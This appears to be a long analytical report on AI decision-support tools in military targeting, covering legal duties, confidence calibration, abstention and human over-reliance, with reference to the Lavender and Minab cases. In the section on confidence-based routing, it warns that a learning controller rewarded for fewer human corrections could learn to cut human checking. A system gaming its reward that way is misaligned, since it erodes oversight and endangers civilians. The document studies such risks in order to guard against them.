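None of these proposals should go into a specification as current law. According to *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate had not taken up its own version since a procedural vote failed that month. Committee staff were then negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the bill had still not been finalised in early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed expires on 3 January 2027. The Senate committee's provisions could well return after that, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the committee.

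### New rules, or better use of the old ones

Blanchard and Bruun describe how, by mid-2025, some policymakers and civil society groups were calling for an international response to decision-support tools, but no forum existed for one. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. They argue that decision-support tools do more than assist, because the tools now help to identify, select and nominate targets and can leave people little part in legally significant decisions. Another argument for binding rules is that existing law leaves much to the attacker's judgment. The state planning a strike decides which precautions are feasible, usually on secret evidence, and may conclude that its software needs no Article 36 review.

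Those who think existing law is enough reply that it binds the commander whatever software the staff used. Israel has similarly argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which it says people verify targets just as they would without AI. Wolf derives specific duties on error rates, thresholds and review from an article written in the 1970s, which supports this side, though he does not claim that the law is sufficient. A new treaty would also have to define its subject. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons depends partly on use, so separate rules for each could overlap or conflict. They consider it defensible to add decision support to the existing talks, to start a new process or to take no specific approach.

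The disagreement is about whether civilians die because the law lacks a duty or because nobody can show that a state ignored one. Minab fits the second explanation better. The duty to verify the school already existed, and outsiders can't fully judge how staff carried it out while the Pentagon withholds its report. The same secrecy would make it hard to check whether a state followed another general rule about human judgement. Binding duties to keep records, test tools and report failures would help more than such a rule, especially if someone outside the chain of command could inspect the results.

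### From legal duty to test

A buyer can write the following checks into a contract now, whichever side prevails.

- To verify from more than one source (Article 57), the tool groups sources that share an origin. Put one old record into three feeds and see whether the screen counts it once.
- To verify the target's present use (Article 57), the tool stores the date of the last real check. Edit a record's spelling and make sure that date doesn't change.
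- To presume civilian use in case of doubt (Article 52), the tool carries contrary evidence into every summary. Add a note about a playground to a test file and look for it in the approver's one-page report.
- To choose feasible precautions (Article 57), the commander sees the error rate at each threshold. Run the tool on cases with known answers, including many ordinary civilian buildings, and count the wrong recommendations.
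- To call off an attack on a protected site (Article 57), the tool sends new facts to the approver after approval. Change a test record at that point and time the alert.
- To keep a legal review valid (Article 36), the system blocks versions that nobody has reviewed. Swap the model and try to obtain a recommendation.
- To exercise human judgement (Directive 3000.09), reviewers have the evidence and time to say no. Plant wrong targets in an exercise at wartime pace and measure how many they reject.
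- To establish responsibility afterwards, the system keeps the data, the version and each person's action. Give an outside investigator only those records and ask for an account of one recommendation.

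## Making a confidence score mean what it says

Most confidence scores are by-products of how the software sorts its inputs, so a commander can't read a tool's error rate from them. A score of 90 per cent has no fixed meaning until someone has used cases with known answers to check how often outputs with that score are correct.

### Where the numbers come from

An image classifier first computes a raw number for each label it can give. A formula called softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent, by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the raw numbers for a picture are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tank". Softmax gives the launcher 84 per cent. If training had produced raw numbers twice as large, the launcher would get 98 per cent, although the picture and the ranking would be the same.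 The shares add up to 100 per cent even when the picture shows a school bus, because the formula has no share for "none of these" unless engineers have added that label.

A tool that scores people measures how closely they resemble people already under suspicion. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a system that the organisation believes was Lavender or something closely related. The system used positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers supply a list of people whom analysts already suspect, along with unlabelled data on a much larger population, and the algorithm looks for features that set the list apart. The resulting score is closer to the chance that a person is on the list than to the chance that the person is a militant. Engineers could correct for this by doubling every score if the list were a random half of all militants,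 but it is unlikely to be random because intelligence services find some militants more easily than others.

The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. Either way, the score depends on whom the labels cover. A source in Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, the +972 investigation, said the training data included civil defence workers. If so, a high score could accurately measure how closely a person resembles the wrong group.

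Language models offer two kinds of confidence score. One is the probability the model assigns to each next piece of text, which reflects wording as well as fact. For example, a model may split its probability between "barracks" and "military housing" although both mean the same thing. The other is a percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the model produces its reasoning, then its answer, then the percentage, each depending on the text before it. Any mistake in the reasoning therefore affects both the answer and the percentage.

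### Measuring calibration

A tool is well calibrated if the share of correct outputs at each confidence score matches that score. To test this, evaluators run the tool on cases with known answers, group the outputs by score and count how many in each group were correct. A reliability diagram plots the results, with stated confidence along the bottom and actual accuracy up the side. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence.

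Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Evaluators take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignore its sign, weight it by the group's share of all outputs and add up the results:

ECE = sum over groups of (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a tool gives 600 outputs a confidence score of 90 per cent, and 78 per cent of them are right. It gives another 400 a score of 60 per cent, and 54 per cent of those are right. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.096, or almost ten percentage points. Among the outputs scored at 90 per cent, a reader would expect 60 to be wrong, but 132 are.

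A supplier can reduce this error to zero without making the tool more useful. The tool in the example is right in 684 of 1,000 cases, so giving every output a score of 68.4 per cent would make it perfectly calibrated but would not show the approver which outputs to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* therefore separately measures whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

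The Brier score helps to expose the trick of putting the same percentage on every output. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The tool scores 0.212 unchanged and 0.216 with the same percentage on every output. If engineers replace its stated confidences of 90% and 60% with the true figures of 78% and 54%, it scores 0.202. Even perfect calibration helps only a little, because the tool is poor at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

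An average can also hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose 600 outputs are marked 90 per cent, of which 500 concern open country and 100 concern towns. If 96 per cent of the open-country outputs and 60 per cent of the town outputs are right, overall accuracy is 90 per cent and the calibration error is zero, yet two in five of the town outputs are wrong. A contract should set a separate limit on calibration error for each kind of place and each sensor, and require enough test cases for each. With only 100 cases, a measured accuracy of 60 per cent is imprecise, and the true accuracy could easily be 50 or 70 per cent.

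### Few real targets, many false alerts

The share of alerts that are right also depends on the base rate, the proportion of real targets among the candidates. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 candidates, of which 2 per cent are real targets. It detects 90 per cent of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. It therefore produces 180 true alerts and 490 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alerts are right.

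If the supplier had tested the same tool on a set in which half the candidates were real targets, 95 per cent of the alerts would have been right. Scores calibrated on that set would be too high in the field, where real targets are much rarer. Outputs marked 90 per cent would be right 90 per cent of the time on the test set but only about 16 per cent of the time in the field.

Engineers can adjust the scores if they know the base rate where the tool will operate. They can estimate it by checking a random sample of candidates by hand, but the estimate goes out of date as the campaign proceeds. If strikes destroy 150 of the 200 real targets and the unchanged tool scans the area again, it will produce 45 true alerts and the same 490 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its alerts will be right.

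### Moving the threshold

The table gives invented figures for the same 10,000 candidates at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Real targets found, of 200 | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 98 | 59% |
| Middle | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Low | 194 | 1,176 | 14% |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one finds 14 more targets but produces 686 more false alerts, or 49 for each additional target. A commander can use calibrated scores to estimate this tradeoff, but not to decide whether it is acceptable. A low threshold endangers more civilians near the strikes, while a high one leaves more enemy weapons in place to kill the attacker's own soldiers and civilians.

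Officers using Lavender reportedly made this choice under pressure. According to Abraham, the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. A senior officer said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days without enough people above the threshold, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The system marked up to 37,000 people, and broader definitions of an operative added police officers and civil defence staff.

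The army reportedly approved wide use of the system after intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Random sampling is a sound way to measure the share of flagged people who fit the label, which is the kind of figure a commander needs. But a 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 wrong names, and affiliation with Hamas also covers people who aren't lawful targets.

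The sample gave a valid error rate only for the threshold in force when staff drew it. If the ranking works at all, people just below a threshold are less likely to be militants than people above it, so lowering the threshold raises the error rate. For example, a list of 20,000 people with a 10 per cent error rate contains 2,000 wrong names. If a lower threshold adds 10,000 people and 40 per cent of those are wrong, the longer list contains 6,000 wrong names, an error rate of 20 per cent. An officer who still quotes the original sample would be giving half the true error rate.

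The Israeli military still disputes the officers' account of Lavender in an explanation (IDF, 2024) last updated in October 2026. Whichever side is right, a force that ranks people and acts on those above a cut-off needs to check a new sample whenever the cut-off changes. The software can withhold new recommendations until someone enters the result.

### When the world no longer matches the test

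Calibration holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gave an example of how badly it can fail under distribution shift. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental algorithm that was first given data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then switched to a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

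These figures come from a general's remarks, not a published test report. He did not say how many images were used or how the algorithm expressed its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the poor performance. Military Times later wrote that the algorithm had performed this way "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test. The case is good evidence that confidence can differ greatly from accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

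More varied training pictures would help, but they are hard to get. As Defense One points out, an engineer can photograph pedestrians from every side but not Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers increasingly add artificial images, but then have to test the model on real photographs because it may have learned quirks of the image generator.

War can also change the data behind a person's score, such as how often they change phone or address. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war or give them to relatives. Behaviour that had been unusual for civilians became ordinary. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows what weight, if any, Lavender gave to such behaviour. A tool that kept its pre-war weights for it would flag more civilians.

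### Recalibration

Engineers can often correct the scores without retraining the model. They collect cases with known answers that were not used in training, record the tool's score for each and whether its answer was right, and fit a curve that converts the old scores into observed accuracy. They then test the curve on another set of cases. For a softmax classifier, a common method called temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by one constant. In the launcher example, dividing 8, 4 and 2 by two lowers the score from 98 per cent to 84 per cent.

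Recalibration can also raise confidence scores. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) used a blood-cell classifier that was right about 94 per cent of the time but gave cautious scores, because researchers had trained it on people's probability judgements. The researchers recalibrated the scores without changing the accuracy. Temperature scaling can also bring scores closer to how often the labels are right, but it doesn't change accuracy because it keeps the order of a model's labels for each image.

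Finding the known answers is the hard part of recalibration. If analysts take them from the old records that feed the tool, recalibration will match the scores to the errors in those records. With those answers, the school at Minab would have counted as a correctly labelled military site. At least some of the answers have to come from fresh checks by people who haven't seen the existing label.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

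A tool can give a set of labels that is likely to contain the right one, instead of one label and a score. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the right label in, for example, at least 90 per cent of cases, even if the original scores aren't calibrated.

Engineers might start with 99 cases with known answers. For each case they note the score the tool gave to the correct label, then sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 15 per cent, every label that scores at least that much in a new case goes into the set. A building that scores 55 per cent for barracks, 30 for school, 10 for warehouse and 5 for farm gets the set "barracks or school".

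The guarantee follows from counting. If a new case comes from the same pool as the 99 old ones, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being in the top 90. This assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived makes no difference. A new sensor, a new season or an enemy who starts using decoys breaks this assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies.

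Even when the assumption holds, a buyer can misread the guarantee. It applies to all candidates taken together, not just to those that the tool recommends. If the tool in the base-rate example gives each of its 670 alerts the single label "target" and every other candidate the single label "not a target", it raises 490 false alerts and misses 20 targets. Its sets then contain the right answer for 94.9 per cent of the 10,000 candidates. That meets a 90 per cent guarantee, although 73 per cent of the alerts are wrong.

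Engineers can set a separate cut-off for each kind of protected building, which limits the share of schools whose set of possible labels leaves out "school". This is worth doing, but a commander still won't know how many of the recommended targets are real. Someone has to measure that on a sample of the recommendations.

### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A simple safeguard against distribution shift is to list the conditions in which evaluators have tested the tool, such as sensor, viewing angle, resolution, season and region. Ordinary software, without AI, then compares each new image with the list and withholds the score if anything falls outside it. This check would probably have withheld scores for the Air Force algorithm's near-vertical images, provided that the software received the viewing angle with them.

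Other differences don't appear in an image's technical details. To catch those, engineers can measure how far the model's internal description of an image, a long list of numbers, is from its descriptions of the training images. They can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Neither method will flag a school in a former barracks if the building looks like the barracks in the training set.

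The tool can then abstain when an input is unfamiliar, when its score is low or when the prediction set contains a protected label. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, answering only the 600 cases marked 90 per cent would reduce the error rate from 32 to 22 per cent. A buyer should ask for the error rate and the share of cases answered at several settings, because a tool can reach a very low error rate by answering almost no cases.

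The buyer also has to decide what happens to the other 400 cases. If those cases keep the label already in the database, abstention will change nothing. They should come off the recommended list until an analyst has resolved them, and the buyer has to plan for the staff time this takes.

### Language models' confidence and abstention

A language model that drafts target reports should leave a gap where the evidence is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models were poor at abstaining, or declining to answer, on most of its datasets. They struggled most with questions that lacked enough evidence, rested on false assumptions or had no agreed answer. Methods that make models reason at length before answering improved their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) helped somewhat.

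*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models, and all were worse than people at abstaining. The gap between their performance at answering and at abstaining was also wider than in versions of the models without the extra reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so a long explanation doesn't show that the evidence was sufficient.

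*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often answered questions they could identify as unanswerable, and that a two-stage correction improved abstention without harming their reasoning. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes the problem partly to training that rewards benchmark performance over recognising limits. Its method bases abstention on whether the model's output is consistent with the evidence supplied. A buyer can use the same idea by deleting the only sentence in a test file that gives a building's function. If the model still names a function, it didn't get the answer from the file.

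The evidence on stated confidence is more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, and calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, so an armed force that replaces a model has to measure the new one's calibration.

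Scores can be useful for ranking even when the percentages are unreliable. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model select 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave at least an even chance of settling, and state its chance for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Ranking with that accuracy would help staff decide what to check first, but it would not justify leaving anything unchecked.

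None of these tests used target files, so their error rates don't apply to military use. But the tests are good reason to keep a model's stated percentage off a target report until evaluators have calibrated it on similar files.

### Old records and conflicting sources

A model's confidence score applies only to the data the model received. A well-calibrated classifier may assign a 95 per cent probability that a picture shows a barracks, but that figure leaves out the chance that the building has changed use since the picture was taken.

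Staff can estimate the chance that an old label still applies by rechecking a random sample of old records. If 28 of 200 buildings with five-year-old records have changed use, that is 14 per cent in five years, or about 3 per cent a year. If the rate stays constant, a seven-year-old label has an 81 per cent chance of still applying. Multiplying this by the classifier's 95 per cent gives about 77 per cent. This estimate is rough, but much closer to the truth than the 95 per cent on the screen. Buildings in towns may change use faster than remote bunkers, so each kind needs its own rate.

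Information about the location of a mobile target goes out of date within hours. Staff usually plan deliberate targets 24 to 96 hours ahead, according to Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, and a mobile vehicle will often have moved by then. Collateral damage estimates can also go out of date. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published online by mistake, with population figures for Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. The data resembled press descriptions of a system for tracking evacuation and planning operations, though the organisation couldn't confirm how the military used it. A forecast of civilian deaths based on such figures would be unreliable even if the blast model were perfect.

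Conflicting sources need similar treatment. Suppose a classifier gives 90 per cent for barracks and 10 per cent for school, but a public map shows a school. Past checks found that the map labelled 60 per cent of schools correctly and mislabelled 1 per cent of barracks as schools. If the map's errors are independent of the classifier's, the chance that the building is a barracks falls from 90 per cent to 13 per cent. A tool that averaged the two sources, or kept the one with the higher score, would hide how much the map entry matters.

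The Decoder repeats a suggestion from the Los Angeles Times report on Minab that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Maps have gaps, especially in poor or closed countries, so a map that shows no school is weak evidence that there is none.

The tool should pass on four separate fields: the model's calibrated score, the date of the last real check, the estimated chance of change since then, and any unresolved conflict in the evidence. A combined figure is useful for sorting the queue, but an analyst who sees only that figure can't tell whether the case needs a new photograph, a second source or a better model. Each later summary and ranking should keep all four fields, and no step should raise the combined figure without new evidence.

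### Letting confidence decide what people check

AI may produce far more detections than analysts can review. In a paper held in West Point's repository, Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College propose that software should decide how much human checking each target gets, based on the AI's confidence and the risk tolerance a commander sets on a dial. At the maximum level of checking, a person verifies every step. At the minimum level, AI performs every step up to the final authorisation, which always stays with a person. At the moderate level, the process also runs automatically, but a person steps in if the classifier's confidence or the assessed risk of unintended harm fails a strict threshold.

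The software would use fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. Confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four of the software's nine rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.25. Each rule outputs 0 for minimum checking, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. If the four rules give 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the target gets moderate checking. An average below 0.25 means minimum checking, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

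Checking low-confidence outputs first is useful when analysts are scarce. If staff can check only 400 of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, a random selection will include about 126 wrong ones. The 400 outputs marked 60 per cent include 184, even though the scores are badly calibrated. But checking only those leaves 132 wrong outputs unchecked in the high-confidence group.

That weakness becomes a serious danger under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differ from its training data. Lowrance and colleagues treat softmax scores as probabilities, although they acknowledge that a classifier trained on summer images may fail in winter. If the controller had received the Air Force algorithm's 90 per cent confidence, and the commander had been willing to accept risk, it would have set checking to the minimum for detections that were wrong three times out of four.

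The dial combines the danger to soldiers from waiting with the danger to civilians from a mistake, so a commander may accept both with one turn. In the paper, commanders are expected to be cautious in a city and bolder in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The setting is also expected to stay constant for some time, so a dial set for open country could still apply when the next detection is in a village.

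The final authorisation is supposed to catch what earlier steps missed, but at the minimum level AI has assembled the whole case, and the officer may have nothing independent to compare it with. Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a learning system could eventually replace the fixed rules, with rewards and penalties based on whether people had to correct its past decisions. Fewer checks lead to fewer corrections, so the system could learn to recommend less and less checking while its error rate stayed the same.

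A safer design would use confidence to add checks but never to remove the last independent one. Cases with unfamiliar inputs, old records, conflicting sources or civilians nearby would go to a person, whatever confidence threshold the commander had set. Staff would also fully check a random sample of the high-confidence cases. A sample of 100 cases rated at 95 per cent confidence should contain about five errors. If staff find 20, they should stop routing by confidence until engineers find the cause.

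The paper reports no experiment but names one as the next step. A useful trial would give two groups of analysts the same hours and the same detections, including some wrong ones with high scores. One group would follow the controller and the other would check cases at random. The evaluators would then count how many wrong targets from each group reached the approver.

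## Showing uncertainty to people who have little time

A well-calibrated score prevents a wrongful strike only if it changes what someone does with the recommendation. That person may have a few minutes, forty other cases and a superior waiting for the list. In experiments, people often respond to information about an adviser's reliability, but they may do so even when that information has no bearing on whether the advice is right.

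### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries, matched for age and university education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were obscured.

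Participants gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested for these conditions or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed (20 of 516), and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592), but these totals include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These estimates are more useful to a buyer, who needs to know what happens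 when the tool is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 44 per cent of all rounds, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have included advice, which is almost exactly the number analysed. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer isn't a rejection. Kahn and colleagues say they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answer.

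Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after advice from an extensively tested adviser and in 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Civilians hardly reacted to the description, switching in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases respectively. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets paid attention to the right kind of information, but it couldn't help them in this experiment because the extensively tested adviser was right no more often than the other. Officers who respond to confidence in this way would benefit from a calibrated tool but would be misled by an overconfident one.

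The cadets were students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, so the experiment can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for civilians, so civilians had less reason to trust what they saw. The experiment described the adviser in words, so the results don't show how people would use a percentage. It also didn't test errors of omission, like the one at Minab, where staff reportedly took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

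### Combat aids that disclosed their reliability

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three earlier Canadian defence research experiments, in which Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands tested what happens when people learn an aid's true reliability. The aid was a simulated device on a soldier's rifle that sends a laser query, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

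In the first study, participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them how reliable it was, they trusted and relied on it more appropriately. In the second, the way the aid switched on and gave its answer affected how much people trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it. In the third, which compared displays, people told friends from enemies more accurately when a graphic faded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together rather than separately.

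The researchers measured skill and caution separately, which a buyer should also do. Their method, signal detection theory, starts from the hit rate (the share of enemies a person engages) and the false-alarm rate (the share of friends the person engages). Skill, or sensitivity, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a soldier engages 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends, which gives a d′ of about 2. A new warning lowers the rates to 69 and 7 per cent. Fewer friends die, but d′ is still about 2, so the soldier has become more cautious and no better at telling people apart. If the display lowered false alarms to 7 per cent and left hits at 84, d′ would rise to about 2.5. More caution may still be worth having. The right amount depends on how many of the people in view are enemies and on the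 cost of each kind of mistake.

Bryant describes these findings without giving effect sizes, and they come from people with rifles in a simulator, whose job differs from that of an analyst with a target file. The finding about placement is still easy to apply. A label's reliability should appear on the label itself, both on the map and in the list, rather than in a panel that the reader has to open.

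Expectations also affect what people see. In another of the Canadian experiments, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. After a briefing about a general threat, they were more likely to report hostile contacts and mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. An analyst who opens a file headed "enemy naval facility" has likewise been told to expect an enemy before seeing the first image.

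### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilian allies. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to say which mark it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless by design. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

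| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People deferred to the robot even though it had introduced itself as fallible. This general disclaimer may have helped a little, but nobody tested a version without it. Making the machine less humanlike didn't help much. When the online adviser only displayed its answer in a text box, people still changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

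Participants who kept their first answer and heard the robot agree became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An analyst could likewise become more confident in a target when a tool agrees because both are relying on the same old record.

People changed their answers far more often in the drone task than in the aircraft experiment. Part of the gap arises because Holbrook and colleagues report only trials in which adviser and participant disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues also include trials in which they agreed. The easier aircraft pictures also showed features that people could compare with a guide, whereas people in the drone task had only a faint memory of what they had seen. In the laboratory, participants who changed their answers to match the robot's were initially 49 per cent confident on average, compared with 66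 per cent for those who kept their answers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people resist bad advice better when they can recheck the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that trained personnel might behave differently.

Asking users how much they trust a tool is not enough to predict how they will use it. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found this with aviators using automation, and also found that heavier workload made them comply with it more. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But an officer may sincerely reject a machine's recommendation on whether to strike and still accept its classification of the building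 as a barracks, which decides most of the moral question.

### Number, label, range or reason

A numerical confidence level lets staff compare cases and apply a threshold. In an experiment with 41 people, Spain and Bliss (2009, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*) varied whether a target-detection aid was an "expert" or a "novice" and whether its confidence was 75, 50 or 25 per cent. People were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert aid. As with the cadets, this is useful only if the aid's confidence matches how often it is right.

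The number also has to measure something the reader cares about. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players commanded aircraft in a naval game, with advice from two AI agents and 30 seconds for each decision. Half of the 26 players in the analysis saw a confidence score based on the probability that the software gave to its chosen move, which is different from the chance that the move will work. The researchers pooled the players who saw scores with those who didn't, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores helped.

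It does show why experience is a poor substitute for a measured score. Players learned the result only after a series of decisions, and after losing they often changed when they attacked, although when they defended mattered more. Analysts get slower and worse feedback. Many never learn whether a strike hit the right people, so they can't tell how reliable a tool is from using it.

A label such as "high confidence" is quicker to read than a number, but one analyst may take it to mean 70 per cent and another 95. The label should come with a fixed definition, preferably a count such as "of 100 recent cases like this, 22 were wrong".

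A range can show how much the evidence leaves open, though hurried readers may remember only the upper figure. Suppose half the weight of the evidence points to a barracks, 40 per cent fits either a barracks or a school, and 10 per cent points to something else. Support for "barracks" then ranges from 50 to 90 per cent. A single figure of 70 would split the unresolved 40 per cent equally between barracks and school without justification.

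Reasons for doubt take longer to read, but they help an analyst decide what to do next. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification (2022)* lists four problems in combining evidence, which could serve as four short messages on a target screen:

- Uncertainty: the evidence about the object is imprecise. A blurred image could show a launcher or a truck, and a sharper one might settle it.
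- Ambiguity: the evidence may belong to a different object. An intercepted call came from this house or the one next door, so someone has to locate it better.
- Conflict: the sources disagree. The classifier gives "barracks" and the map gives "school", and an analyst has to find out why.
- Ignorance: the right answer may not be among the tool's labels. A person has to describe the place afresh.

The *Transferable Belief Model* article argues that software must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to decision-makers. This is an engineering argument, and an experiment is still needed to show that hurried readers use messages about these well. The screen should show only the messages that apply.

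Evidence against the target, such as "playground visible since 2018", is quick to read and, as the Minab case suggests, harder to dismiss than a general warning that the information is old. An empty box for such evidence looks like an all-clear, so the software should fill it with either "searched five sources and found nothing" or "no search done".

| Display | Main strength | Main danger | Experimental support |
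|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Staff can compare cases | False precision | People complied more with a confident expert aid (Spain and Bliss) |
| Label | Fast to read | Readers define it differently | Cadets responded, civilians hardly did (Kahn and colleagues) |
| Fading graphic | Visible without extra reading | Hard to quote in a report | People identified friends and enemies better (Bryant) |
| Range | Shows what is unresolved | Readers remember one end | None in the experiments described here |
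| Reason for doubt | Points to the next check | Stock phrases that people skip | None in the experiments described here |
| Evidence against the target | Specific and quick to grasp | An empty box looks reassuring | None in the experiments described here |

On present evidence, a sensible screen would show the identification with a calibrated number or defined label, and the strongest contrary fact directly beneath it. The range and the full list of reasons can be one click away.

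Better displays of confidence can't correct a badly chosen question. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept that calibrated trust is a good aim for well-defined problems, but not where the goals and options are themselves uncertain. They imagine a hiker who follows a tool's correct advice about the shortest path and gets hurt in a storm because the path has no shelter. Similarly, an approver can receive a well-founded estimate that a building is 92 per cent likely to be a barracks when the better question is whether to wait for tomorrow's satellite pass. Besides "approve" and "reject", the screen should therefore have a third button that sends the case back for more evidence and is as easy to use as "approve".

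### How many minutes each target gets

The amount of doubt a reviewer can take in depends on the time available:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each is on duty ÷ targets

Suppose a command keeps twenty review posts staffed for 24 hours. That gives 28,800 minutes of work, or 28.8 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and 5.8 minutes per target for 5,000. These figures don't describe any real headquarters, and they are upper limits because they assume that nobody takes a break, attends a briefing or does any other job. Staffing twenty posts around the clock also takes sixty people on eight-hour shifts. If the command has only twenty people and each works 12 hours, the time per target for 1,000 targets drops to 14.4 minutes.

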